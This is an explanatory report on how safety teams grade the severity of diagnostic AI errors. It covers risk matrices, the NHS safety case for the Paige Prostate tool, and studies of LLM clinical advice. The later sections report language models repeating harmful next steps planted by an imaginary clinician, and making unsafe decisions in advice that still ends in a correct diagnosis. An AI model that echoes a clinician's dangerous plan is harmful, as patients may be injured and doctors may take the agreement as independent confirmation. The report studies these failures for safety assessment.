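If a panel cannot agree, *Severity Classification Scheme* suggests drawing an event tree, a diagram that starts from the hazard and branches wherever something could stop it or make it worse. The tree often shows that panel members have made different assumptions. For example, one clinician may expect every patient to have another scan within a year, while a colleague does not. If they still disagree, EUROCONTROL advises recording all the views. When indicators point to different classes, assessors can start with the most severe, although this may be too cautious.

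### Severity and likelihood of the same outcome

Once the panel has graded the severity of an outcome, the standards' definition of risk calls for the likelihood of that same outcome. A panel that grades the severity of a death must therefore use the likelihood of death, not the likelihood of a missed cancer or a milder outcome. Johner Institute makes a similar point for manufacturers, noting that their choice of which harm to enter in the risk table also affects the probability that goes with it.

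Suppose the lung AI misses 500 nodules in a year. Radiologists spot 450 of them anyway, and 47 of the other 50 are harmless. Two are cancers that a later scan finds, and those patients need heavier treatment but recover. The last is a cancer that kills the patient. A nodule the AI misses thus has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to death and a 497 in 500 chance of doing no harm.

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating |
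|---|---|---|
| Death (major) | Death (low) | 3 |
| No harm (minor) | No harm (very high) | 3 |
| Death (major) | No harm (very high) | 5 |
| No harm (minor) | Death (low) | 1 |

The first two rows describe real outcomes of a missed nodule, although no team would bother to log the second. The other two don't describe anything that happens at this hospital. A rating of 5 would be right for an AI whose misses nearly always killed the patient, and a rating of 1 for an AI whose misses occasionally caused inconvenience. A team could arrive at either rating by discussing severity and likelihood in separate meetings.

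### The case for the rule and the case against it

The main argument for grading the worst credible consequence is that an average can hide rare disasters. The average harm across all 500 missed nodules looks small because 497 patients come to no harm. A team that looked only at the average might leave the hazard uncorrected, even though preventing the one death is much of the purpose of grading severity.

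The rule is also practical for new AI tools. Nobody yet knows how often their errors will injure patients, but a panel can still establish that a missed lung cancer can kill.

The main argument against the rule is that it gives almost every hazard the same grade. TEWV takes the typical view because almost any hazard in health software could lead to death in extraordinary circumstances. Errors by diagnostic AI can lead to death even in fairly ordinary circumstances. A missed cancer, stroke or blood clot can kill, and so can a false positive, since a needless biopsy occasionally causes a fatal complication. If a panel accepts all these chains of events as credible, it will grade nearly every hazard as major, and severity will no longer help to rank them.

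The ranking then depends entirely on likelihood, which the team does not know for a new tool. Worst credible grading lets the team assign severity without frequency data, but the team still needs that data to fill in the likelihood column.

A stricter reading of "credible" would spread the grades out again, but a grade would then depend heavily on one judgement. If the panel decides that a chain of events leading to death falls just short of credible, the grade could drop from major to minor.

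TEWV's typical view also spreads the grades out, but it can remove the fatal outcome from the log altogether.

An improbable death goes in the matrix at major severity and very low likelihood, so a team does not need to lower the severity to show that the death is unlikely.

### Grading several outcomes, or adding them up

One response to the bunching problem is to grade several outcomes of each hazard, as van Vroonhoven recommends under ISO 14971. For a missed nodule, the log would have one line for death, which is rare, and another for heavier treatment, which is milder but more frequent, so the team would see both. This makes the log longer and gives the team more likelihoods to estimate. The team also still has to decide how to compare a hazard that has one grave outcome with a hazard that has four moderate ones.

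Expected harm offers a way to make that comparison. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, describes risk in technical terms as the product of the likelihood and severity of harm. Adding up these products for all the outcomes of a hazard gives its expected harm:

E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p is the probability of each outcome, or the number of cases expected in a year, and h is the harm in each case, which has to be a number, such as years of healthy life lost. The table compares the lung AI's missed nodules with its false flags, again with invented figures.

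| Error | Outcome | Cases a year | Years lost per case | Years lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed nodule | Death | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Missed nodule | Heavier treatment | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| False flag | Needless biopsy without complications | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| False flag | Collapsed lung after a biopsy | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| False flag | Death after a biopsy | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |

The worst credible consequence of both missed nodules and false flags is death, so both are major errors. Expected harm is much higher for missed nodules, at 12 years, than for false flags, at 2.2 years.

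The result depends on the weights. The table counts a needless biopsy as a loss of about four days. If patients considered the pain and worry as bad as losing five weeks (0.1 years), the total for false flags would rise to 11.2 years, almost level with missed nodules. Habli argues that risk is partly a social construct, not just a quantity to calculate, and that the people affected should help decide what is acceptable. Patients would be the obvious people to ask about the weight of a biopsy.

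Expected harm also brings back the averaging that the worst credible rule is meant to prevent. With the weights in the table, 1,000 needless biopsies count the same as one death. A team can reasonably use both, grading severity by the worst credible consequence and checking the ranking against expected harm wherever it has usable numbers.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The matrix that turns severity grades into risk ratings can mislead even when the grades are well chosen. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had tested whether these matrices improve decisions. Analyzing them mathematically, Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

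The NHS matrix can do both. Take two invented risks for patients whose scans an AI has misread.

- Each patient has a 95% chance of losing one day to a needless repeat scan. The severity is minor and the likelihood very high, so the rating is 3. The expected loss is 0.95 days.
- Each patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death that costs ten years of life, or 3,650 days. The severity is major. If the team calls the likelihood very low, the rating is 2. The expected loss is 3.65 days.

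The chance of death carries almost four times as much expected harm as the other risk, but it gets the lower rating. If the team classed 1 in 1,000 as "low" instead of "very low", the two risks would tie at 3. Ties can also hide large differences, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and a 1 in a million chance could both count as "very low" and rate 2.

The matrix puts the risks in this example in the wrong order because severity and frequency are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe outcomes are less frequent. Diagnostic errors often fit this pattern, since many cause minor inconvenience and a few cause death. Cox showed that ranking such risks at random can be better than using a matrix, as described on the blog Eight to Late (2009). A coin toss would order the two risks above correctly half the time, while the matrix always gets them wrong.

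If a team grades every hazard as major, this kind of reversal cannot happen, because all the hazards are in the same column and a more likely death never gets a lower rating than a less likely one. But there are more ties, since low and medium likelihood both give a rating of 3.

Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices, agrees that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings, but finds matrices very effective for getting results quickly in a workshop and for presenting data. In *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2023) adds that many critics blame the tool for flaws in how people use it, and that blind trust in quantitative analysis is just as bad.

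Talbot is right that expected harm is no better than the figures that go into it, as the biopsy example shows. But even a careful, unbiased, experienced team could produce the wrong ranking above by following the definitions. The mistake would do little damage if the team used the matrix to start a discussion and then checked the close cases with numbers. In English digital safety work, however, the rating determines whether the team must reduce a risk or may accept it.

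## How were the hazards of a prostate biopsy AI graded in the NHS?

Jia and colleagues applied the worst credible rule in their safety case for Paige Prostate. They identified and graded eight hazards of using the tool at one of the three English hospitals. One hazard was a marker that points at the wrong tissue, and they judged its worst credible consequence to be that the pathologist finds the cancer anyway.

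Seven people wrote the paper. Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli work on safety at the University of York. Clare Verrill, of Oxford's hospital pathology department, led the wider study of the tool, and two of her Oxford colleagues also contributed. The other two came from Paige, the tool's vendor. Margaret Horton worked there at the time and took part in the analysis. Mufaddal Jafferji helped edit the text and still worked there at publication. Vendor staff know best how the tool fails, but they also have an interest in its hazards being graded as mild.

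### From the biopsy to the "AI button"

The team began by mapping the steps a biopsy goes through in the hospital, because some hazards depend on those steps. Once the slides are scanned, the hospital's computer system selects the prostate slides, removes details that identify patients and sends the images to Paige. A detection module labels each slide suspicious or not suspicious. Only suspicious slides go on to a grading module, which proposes a Gleason score and measures the tumour.

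The pathologist can then click an "AI button" to reveal the results. This is a concurrent read, so the pathologist does not have to reach a diagnosis before clicking. For a slide without suspicious tissue, the screen shows only a short message saying so. For a suspicious slide, it shows the proposed grade, the marker and the tissue map, an overlay that fogs out benign tissue.

Paige trained the detection module on whole slides labelled benign or cancerous from pathology reports, without outlines of the tumours. The marker's position is a by-product of learning to classify slides, so the software can correctly classify a slide as cancerous but place its marker on healthy tissue.

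### Eight hazards from five guide words

The team used SHARD, a version of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for computer-based systems, to find the hazards. The analysts apply five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and incorrect) to each flow of information in the workflow, and ask what would happen if it went wrong in each of these ways.

The hazard under "omission" was a false negative, and the hazard under "commission", which means doing something unintended, was a false positive. "Late" covered a delayed result, while "early" had no practical meaning here. "Incorrect" covered five hazards in which the AI correctly flags a cancerous slide but gets another part of the output wrong.

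| Hazard | What goes wrong | Probability | Severity | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI passes a cancerous slide as benign | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H2 | The AI flags a benign slide as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H3 | The slide is rightly flagged, but the marker is on benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| H4 | The slide is rightly flagged, but the map shows only part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
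| H5 | The slide is rightly flagged, but the map shows benign tissue as well as the tumour | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| H6 | The slide is rightly flagged, but the map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H7 | The slide is rightly flagged, but the Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| H8 | The result is late or missing | Low | Negligible | Minor |

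A marker on a less aggressive part of the tumour does not count as H3, because Paige designed the marker to show where cancer is most certain rather than where it is most aggressive. A wrong tumour length is not a separate hazard either, since the software calculates the length from the map.

The team then applied the guide words to the technical workflow, with help from the IT manager of one hospital's pathology department. They found a cause of H1 and H2 unrelated to image analysis. Because the hospital removes patients' identities from the slides, a result could come back attached to the wrong patient. To prevent this, the hospital uses a unique link for each patient that opens the matching results from the laboratory system. The team judged that this control roughly offset the added risk, so they left the risk of H1 and H2 unchanged from the hazard log Paige had kept during development.

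### The scales and the matrix

The team wrote its own scales instead of using the five English grades. Severity has four levels:

- Negligible: no injury, or a slight one.
- Minor: a minor injury from which the patient should recover.
- Moderate: severe injury or incapacity from which the patient should recover.
- Significant: death or permanent harm.

Probability is rated low ("unlikely to happen, rare, remote"), medium (can happen, but not frequently) or high (likely or frequent). The matrix combines probability with severity.

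| Probability | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor | Moderate | Major | Major |
| Medium | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Low | Minor | Minor | Minor | Moderate |

A minor risk needs no mitigation. A moderate risk needs either mitigation or a justification that the benefits outweigh it. A major risk is unacceptable, and the hospital must mitigate it. None of the eight hazards was rated major, and the team concluded that the tool needed no further controls.

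The descriptions of the ratings do not quite fit the matrix. The team describes a moderate risk as one where "non-serious injury" is possible, but a low-probability death also counts as moderate. It describes a minor risk as one where no injury is possible, but a low-probability severe injury counts as minor.

The team graded H3 "negligible", and every rating in that column is minor, whatever the probability. H3 would therefore be a minor risk even if the marker missed the tumour on every slide.

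### Reasons for the grades

The severity grades depend on how much each finding affects a patient's treatment. Whether the patient has cancer matters most, because it determines whether he enters the cancer pathway or goes home. The Gleason score comes next, followed by the extent of the tumour.

The team therefore graded false negatives and false positives as significant. A false negative could delay the patient's treatment, and a false positive could lead to needless repeat biopsies. In the hazard table, both grades apply on the condition that the error affects the whole case and the pathologist makes the same mistake. The three map errors (H4 to H6) are minor because they mostly affect the estimate of the tumour's extent. A late result is negligible because the pathologist can report the biopsy without it.

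Jia and colleagues graded a discrepant Gleason score (hazard H7) as moderate rather than significant, although they accept that it could lead to overtreatment, undertreatment or long-term side effects. They give two reasons. The first is that only slides already flagged as suspicious reach the grading module, so a missed cancer never gets a wrong score. That limits when the hazard can arise, but does not make a wrong score less harmful. The second, stronger reason is that doctors also weigh blood tests, the stage of the cancer and other findings before they choose a treatment. But those checks reduce the chance of harm, not its severity, and a man whose needless operation leaves him incontinent for life has suffered permanent harm. If the team had graded H7 by that outcome, its medium probability would have made it a major risk.

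The team acknowledges that it graded probability from its experience of using the tool, not from counts, and calls the analysis primarily qualitative. Some published figures are hard to reconcile with the grades. Innolitics reproduces the results of a test that Paige submitted to the FDA, in which the AI wrongly flagged 25 of 417 benign slides (6%). That rate could be graded "low", but the definition of medium, "can happen but not frequently", fits at least as well, and a medium grade would make a false positive a major risk. The team observed that false positives are more common than false negatives, because Paige favoured catching cancers over avoiding false alarms, but with only three levels available it graded both "low".

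The medium probability for H7 is also open to doubt. A year later, Browning and colleagues reported disagreements over grade group in over a third of cancers at one hospital and about half at another. Those rates would support "high", which would result in another major rating. If only gaps of more than one grade group count, the figures fall to 7% and 13%, and "medium" looks reasonable.

### A correct flag with the marker in the wrong place

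Hazard H3 has the lowest possible severity grade. In H3, the AI correctly flags a slide as cancerous but marks a spot with healthy glands. This can cause harm if the pathologist assumes the marker shows why the AI flagged the slide, sees healthy glands there and concludes that the AI raised a false alarm.

That conclusion would often be correct, because the marker also sits on benign tissue when the AI has wrongly flagged a benign slide (H2). Jia and colleagues list the marker as a risk control for H2, since it lets the pathologist check what the AI reacted to. But H2 and H3 can look the same to the pathologist at the marked spot, and dismissing the flag in H3 may leave a cancer unreported.

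The FDA test gives some idea of how often each occurs. The AI passed 9 of 311 cancerous slides as benign and flagged the other 302, but on 8 of those it put the marker in the wrong place. Including the 25 false positives, 33 flagged slides had the marker on non-cancerous tissue, and about a quarter of them had cancer elsewhere. That proportion could be quite different in ordinary practice, because nearly half of the cancerous slides in the test had tumours of half a millimetre or less, which Paige deliberately included as difficult examples, and because the NHS version also has the tissue map.

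In that test, a correct flag with a misplaced marker counted as a false negative, as did a slide wrongly passed as benign. Eight of the AI's 17 false negatives were correct flags with misplaced markers. In the English safety case, the two errors are at opposite ends of the severity scale.

The FDA's approved workflow shows why one might count them together. After the pathologist has reviewed the whole slide and found no cancer, the AI's flag prompts a second look, starting at the marked spot. If that spot is healthy tissue, the pathologist may well stop there and keep the wrong diagnosis. The patient is no worse off than he would have been without the AI, but it has failed to help him when he needed it. In a concurrent read, a misplaced marker can do more damage because the pathologist may look at it before searching the rest of the slide.

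### How the team reached "negligible"

Jia and colleagues analysed H3 with a bow tie diagram, which shows the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with the controls in between. The consequence on their diagram is a failure to detect cancer on the slide. They also note that the same hazard can have different credible consequences, and that a pathologist who never opens the marker may still get the right answer.

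Based on "the current deployment experience", they then settle on "successful detection" as the worst credible consequence of H3 and grade its severity as negligible. They add that the observation period limits this judgement. The severity would need updating if pathologists became less vigilant in searching the rest of the tissue.

Jia and colleagues do not report how many misplaced markers pathologists encountered in the hospital, but they describe one, on a slide with 0.6 mm of low-grade cancer. The tissue map did highlight the tumour, along with some benign tissue. Other samples from the same patient also contained cancer, so the patient would almost certainly still have received a cancer diagnosis even if the pathologist had overlooked the tumour on that slide. Jia and colleagues use the example to illustrate that pathologists rarely rely on the marker alone. The example is consistent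 with that claim, but a single slide cannot show how pathologists usually behave.

Browning and colleagues counted the AI as correct on a cancer case if it flagged any area in the case, so their accuracy figures do not show how often it misplaced a marker. Their reference standard was the final diagnosis, which the pathologist made with the AI's help. If a misplaced marker had led a pathologist to report a cancer as benign, the case would have been counted as benign.

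Even if pathologists did find the cancer every time, that would not rule out a missed cancer as a credible outcome. The team used the worst outcome it had seen to judge the worst that could happen. In that outcome, the pathologist detects the cancer and the error does the patient no harm, so the worst credible consequence of H3 is the same as the best.

For the false negative (H1), the team instead graded what happens if the pathologist also misses the cancer. If they had graded it on the deployment experience, they might have called it negligible as well, since the paper reports no patient harmed by a false negative.

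### The reader study

Jia and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment from outside the hospital, in which a pathologist correctly called a slide cancerous but changed the answer to benign after seeing a misplaced marker.

Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment in *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains*. Sixteen pathologists each read 610 slides, of which 190 contained cancer or tissue suspicious for it. They first classified each slide without help and could not change that answer. Immediately afterwards, they saw the AI's output and classified the slide again. They could also defer, for example to ask for another stain. This produced 9,760 pairs of reads. Paige paid for the study and employed most of its authors.

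With the AI, the pathologists' average sensitivity for detecting cancer rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, counting deferrals as correct. In 59 pairs, a pathologist who had wrongly called a cancerous slide benign changed the answer to cancer.

In four pairs the change went the other way, from cancer to benign. The AI had correctly flagged the slide in all four, and each change came from a different pathologist. Raciti and colleagues thought the pathologists had probably entered the wrong answer by accident. This is plausible for at least some of the four, since the cancers took up as much as 80% of the tissue and a pathologist is unlikely to overlook a tumour that large. On one slide, however, the marker was in the wrong place.

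The evidence that a misplaced marker can lead a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis comes from a single read, which may have been a slip. Jia and colleagues' account leaves out that explanation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it was.

One read still helps show what is credible. It should be compared only with reads that involved a misplaced marker, because most of the 9,760 pairs did not. The 16 pathologists made 2,960 reads of the 185 slides that the AI correctly flagged. If the marker missed the tumour as often as in the FDA test, on 8 of 302 flagged slides, then only about 80 of those reads involved a misplaced marker. One reversal in 80 would not be remote. This estimate is very rough, because it uses a rate from a different set of slides and depends on one ambiguous event.

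In the experiment, unlike in the hospital, the pathologists committed to an answer before they saw the marker, which should have made them harder to mislead than colleagues who see it from the start. But other differences should have made them easier to mislead, because they saw only one slide per patient, could not order stains to settle a doubt, had no tissue map, and knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answer.

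### What the tissue map adds

Jia and colleagues base much of their argument on the tissue map, which Paige added to the British and European versions after the reader study. The map shows every area that the software flags as suspicious, which discourages pathologists from fixating on one spot. Jia and colleagues therefore rated the risk of H3 lower than it was in Paige's earlier hazard log.

This is a reasonable answer to the reader study. On the slide with the 0.6 mm tumour, a pathologist who looked only at the marker would have seen healthy tissue, but one who checked all the highlighted areas would have reached the cancer. However, Jia and colleagues do not report a comparison of pathologists with and without the map, so the size of the effect is unknown.

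The map and the marker also come from the same detection module, so one software weakness could make both wrong. The hazard list already includes such a case, H6, in which the map highlights only benign tissue and fogs out the tumour. Since the marker shows the most suspicious point on the slide, it will presumably be on benign tissue too. The extra control would then fail to expose a misplaced marker and would also hide the tumour from the pathologist. The team graded the severity of H6 as minor, meaning an injury from which the patient should recover, but an overlooked cancer can do far more harm.

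Even a very reliable map would not justify a grade of negligible, because it would reduce the likelihood of a missed cancer but not its severity.

### Before or after the pathologist steps in?

Jia and colleagues state that their risk ratings apply after the controls within the Paige system but "before the intervention of clinicians". A reader can therefore take the ratings to describe the tool alone, with the pathologists' skill as an extra margin of safety.

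The grade for H3 is instead based on a "successful detection" by a pathologist, who looks past the marker and finds the tumour. If nobody had intervened, the marker would have pointed at benign tissue and the cancer would have gone unreported. The bow tie diagram for H3 includes pathologists among the controls.

H8's severity is negligible only because a pathologist can report the biopsy without the AI, so this grade also depends on clinicians. Relying on them is easier to defend here than in H3, where the pathologist has to overcome wrong information. Pathologists read biopsies before the tool arrived, and a missing result leaves them with the normal service. The grade holds as long as they notice that the result is missing and do not mistake it for an all-clear. Paige's controls include error messages for this purpose.

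The FDA also relied on pathologists when it authorised the tool, naming their professional evaluation and the further tests they can order as a mitigation for false results. Counting a clinician as a control is acceptable, provided that the hazard log shows where the team has done so. A reader of this log would reasonably believe that H3 is harmless before any pathologist steps in, and would see no reason to monitor how carefully pathologists search flagged slides.

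### Where a loss of vigilance enters the rating

The team's definition of probability adds to the difficulty. They first describe risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, as ISO 14971 does, but when they grade the hazards, they estimate the probability of the hazard itself. For H3, this is the chance that the marker lands on benign tissue. Their reasons are that clinicians are very good at stopping harm from reaching patients and that the analysis is meant to explain how the AI behaves.

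For a false negative, the team combines the frequency of the AI's error with the harm that follows if nobody corrects it. This is cautious because the rating does not rely on the pathologist catching the error. For H3, the team combines the frequency of the error with the outcome after the pathologist has corrected it, so that rating is not cautious in the same way.

It also means that a change in the pathologists' behaviour can alter the severity of H3 but not its probability, because how carefully they search doesn't affect where the software puts the marker. This explains why Jia and colleagues write that a loss of vigilance would change the severity.

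Under ISO 14971, it would instead raise the probability of harm, as the fall in the correction rate did in the earlier example of 1,000 men. A team tracking that probability could see the increase and act on it. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the severity rating would stay the same until somebody decided that "successful detection" was no longer the worst credible outcome. The rating might then jump from the lowest grade to the highest.

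They recommend logging the diagnoses of the AI and the pathologists and comparing them in regular audits, but they set no threshold for regrading H3 and no date for a review.

A loss of vigilance is also foreseeable. Later in the same paper, Jia and colleagues warn that pathologists may gradually come to trust the AI implicitly, which could make them less effective as a risk control. The English standards cover foreseeable hazards as well as known ones. If the team can already foresee that pathologists may stop searching, a missed cancer is a credible consequence now.

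The safety case sets out a tree of claims, and the top one is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying the tool. The branch for the five "incorrect" hazards ends in a claim that testing, instructions and training control their causes, with the tissue map as an additional control for H3. Every claim at the end of a branch is marked with the symbol for "to be developed". The published version shows which evidence the argument needs but does not include that evidence, which was to come from the wider evaluation and the hospitals' own safety teams.

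### Regrading the misplaced marker

The team graded the false negative by following the error through to the patient, and H3 looks different when graded the same way. Suppose the AI flags the only slide with cancer but marks benign tissue on it. The pathologist checks the marked spot, takes the flag for a false alarm and misses a small tumour elsewhere on the slide. The pathologist then reports the biopsy as benign, and the patient leaves the cancer pathway. If the tumour is aggressive, it may spread and kill him.

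Each step in this chain is plausible. The marker missed the tumour in the FDA test and again in the hospital. Pathologists do overlook small cancers, and avoiding such errors is the main reason for buying the tool. The severity of H3 should therefore be "significant".

The table shows the effect on the rating. It treats the published grade of negligible as equivalent to "minor" on the NHS scale.

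| Matrix and likelihood | H3 as published | Missed cancer, one patient | Missed cancers, several patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, low | Minor | Moderate | Moderate |
| NHS, very low | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NHS, low | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In Jia and colleagues' matrix, H3 moves from minor to moderate. The hospital would then have to add a control or explain in writing why the benefits outweigh the risk. The explanation would not be hard to write, because in the reader study the AI led to 59 corrections from benign to cancer and four changes in the opposite direction. The hospital could still use the tool after regrading H3, but somebody would have to monitor the hazard.

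H3 is probably less dangerous than a false negative, because the flag alerts the pathologist that something on the slide may be wrong, and the map may show where. The pathologist could also find the cancer on the patient's other slides. These factors lower the likelihood of harm, which the NHS matrix takes into account. If the team judged a patient's death to be very unlikely, the rating would be 2 instead of 3.

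If a whole department stops searching beyond the marker, every later misplaced marker exposes another patient to the same failure, and several could come to harm before anyone notices. On the NHS scale, harm to several patients rather than one would make the severity catastrophic. Even at low likelihood, the change in behaviour that Jia and colleagues set aside for a future update could therefore move H3 from the lowest rating on the NHS matrix to 4, which is unacceptable.

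## How severe are the errors that diagnostic AI makes?

The Paige Prostate team graded types of error in advance. Other researchers have collected answers that AI systems gave and asked clinicians how badly the wrong ones could hurt a patient. Several of these studies tested large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, on written cases. The LLMs' error rates are a poor guide to those of tools that read slides or scans, but the problems of grading severity are much the same.

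These studies grade potential harm, as if nobody had corrected the AI's output.

### Severe errors in consultation advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced the NOHARM test, which is based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in writing. The paper came out in December 2025, and a later revision added 2026 models such as GPT-5.5. The test has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and ten variants of each case that differ only in irrelevant details.

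NOHARM tests management advice as well as diagnosis. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving it more slowly, with other drugs to dampen the reaction.

To grade such answers, the researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9, using the WHO's definitions of harm.

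- 7, 8 or 9: the doctor should take the action, and leaving it out could do mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm.
- 4 to 6: the benefit is uncertain, and the action has no harm grade.
- 3, 2 or 1: the doctor should not take the action, and taking it could do mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) harm.

The main comparison covered 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the AI left out something the patient needed.

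Omissions are hard to notice because an incomplete answer looks complete to someone who trusts it. But the number of omissions probably overstates the danger somewhat. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. An omission also does no harm if the doctor thinks of the action anyway.

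For comparison, the researchers scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing in every case. Doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any of the LLMs. This is a weak baseline, since a real doctor without AI would do something.

A randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians gives a better comparison. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans for errors, giving severe ones the most weight. Physicians scored higher when they had AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the advice GPT-5.4 gave them.

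Hazard logs usually count the clinician as a control against wrong output. The physicians in this study also disregarded correct output, so a team that credits clinicians with catching errors should allow for some correct output being lost.

### Unsafe decisions behind a correct diagnosis

An AI can also give dangerous advice before reaching the right diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) audited such cases by replaying patients' records step by step. At each step, the AI saw only the results available by then and proposed tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.

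The audit covered 300 cases and seven AI systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an August 2026 release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each run consisted of one system working through one case. In a sample of 300 runs, three people with clinical backgrounds graded every decision from 0 (no harm) to 3 (a credible risk of death, permanent disability or similar). They graded each decision by its most serious credible consequence, essentially the "worst credible" rule. Senior physicians settled the wide disagreements. The researchers called a decision potentially unsafe if it scored 2 or 3.

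| Source of cases | Runs with an acceptable final diagnosis that included a potentially unsafe decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital | 55.2% | 42.9–66.9% |
| Heart patients at a US hospital | 76.2% | 59.5–87.5% |
| Teaching cases from several specialties | 39.6% | 25.8–55.3% |

The US figure comes only from models that the researchers could run on their own computers, because the data rules did not allow them to send the records to commercial services. The same models scored 63.6% on the Chinese cases, so part of the gap between the two hospitals comes from the use of weaker models.

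The headline figures count a whole run as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe decision, and a hospital stay in the study had about five decision points. In the Chinese hospital, 23% of individual decisions at admission and 29% at the last step before discharge carried moderate or severe potential harm. Severe potential harm appeared in 11.3% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis. As in NOHARM, the most common failure was an omission, in this case of an urgent action.

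Correcting the AI did not always make the patient safe. The researchers took 150 first errors and let the same system continue after different kinds of feedback. When they only rejected the decision and asked the AI to reconsider, it fixed the error 24.8% of the time. When they explained the problem and the right action, it fixed the error 73.6% of the time. But within the next two steps, the AI made a new, unrelated unsafe decision after 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. One possible reason is that the AI kept relying on a correction after new test results made it outdated.

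A pathologist who overrules a slide-reading AI has dealt with the error for that slide. But an AI that advises throughout a patient's stay bases its later advice partly on any correction, so the hazard log may need a separate entry for what happens after a correction.

### Harmful suggestions that models repeat

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs act as a safety net when the clinician is wrong. The study used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models. Variants of the same model usually differ in how much time they have to reason.

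The researchers gave each model the case and the views of an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed next steps that could delay care or injure the patient. Independent clinicians had graded these steps using the WHO's classes, which range from mild harm to death. Each model worked through every case 20 times, and the table shows the percentage of harmful steps that it repeated at least once.

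| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 21 variants | 58.4 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 32.1 |

The more dangerous a step was, the less likely most models were to repeat it. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models in the table, repeated steps at nearly the same rate regardless of danger. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a set of only 27 steps, so a single step would change a model's figure by almost four points.

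The test is also strict, because it counts a step that a model repeated even once in 20 attempts. The averages fall to 21.8%, 23.0%, 9.7% and 5.3% if only steps repeated in more than half of a model's attempts are counted. The researchers planted the harmful steps, so these figures don't show how often such advice would come up in a real clinic.

The results still matter for safety cases that treat an AI as a second opinion. Paige Prostate receives the slides without the pathologist's diagnosis, so a pathologist's mistake cannot influence its output. A chatbot that has been given the doctor's suspected diagnosis may repeat the doctor's mistake, and the doctor may take that as independent confirmation.

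### How far do raters agree on severity?

All these grades depend on human judgement, and clinicians often disagree about how bad an error is. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 34 LLMs on 169 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions. Two radiologists and a senior trainee graded the likely clinical consequence of each wrong answer without knowing which models had chosen it. They graded 25% of the wrong answers as low severity, 52% as moderate and 23% as high.

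These shares cover all 572 wrong options in the questions, whether or not a model chose them, so they don't measure how often the models chose dangerous ones.

The three raters also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. The usual measure of agreement is kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

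On average, pairs of raters gave the same severity grade 46% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 34% agreement. Kappa was therefore 0.12 / 0.66, or 0.18. Because agreement was so low, Farajiamiri and colleagues treat their severity results as exploratory.

Chen and colleagues also found that raters agreed poorly on harm. In a pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds judged whether each of 50 errors carried moderate or severe potential harm, and κ was 0.16. The main audit used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can account for how far apart two grades are. Alpha was 0.23 for harm but 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable. On about 15% of the decisions, the three raters were at least two grades apart on harm, which is the gap between no potential harm and moderate potential harm.

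Wu and colleagues reported far higher agreement, 95.5%, on which actions were appropriate or inappropriate, but they counted three ratings as agreeing if they fell within a range of three points. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore counted as agreement, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The 95.5% shows that the physicians agreed on what a doctor should do, but not that they agreed on how harmful an error would be.

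When raters disagree, the final grade depends on the rule for combining their grades. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 70% chance of calling a given error severe.

| Rule | Chance that the error ends up graded severe |
|---|---|
| One rater is enough | 97% |
| Two of the three must agree | 78% |
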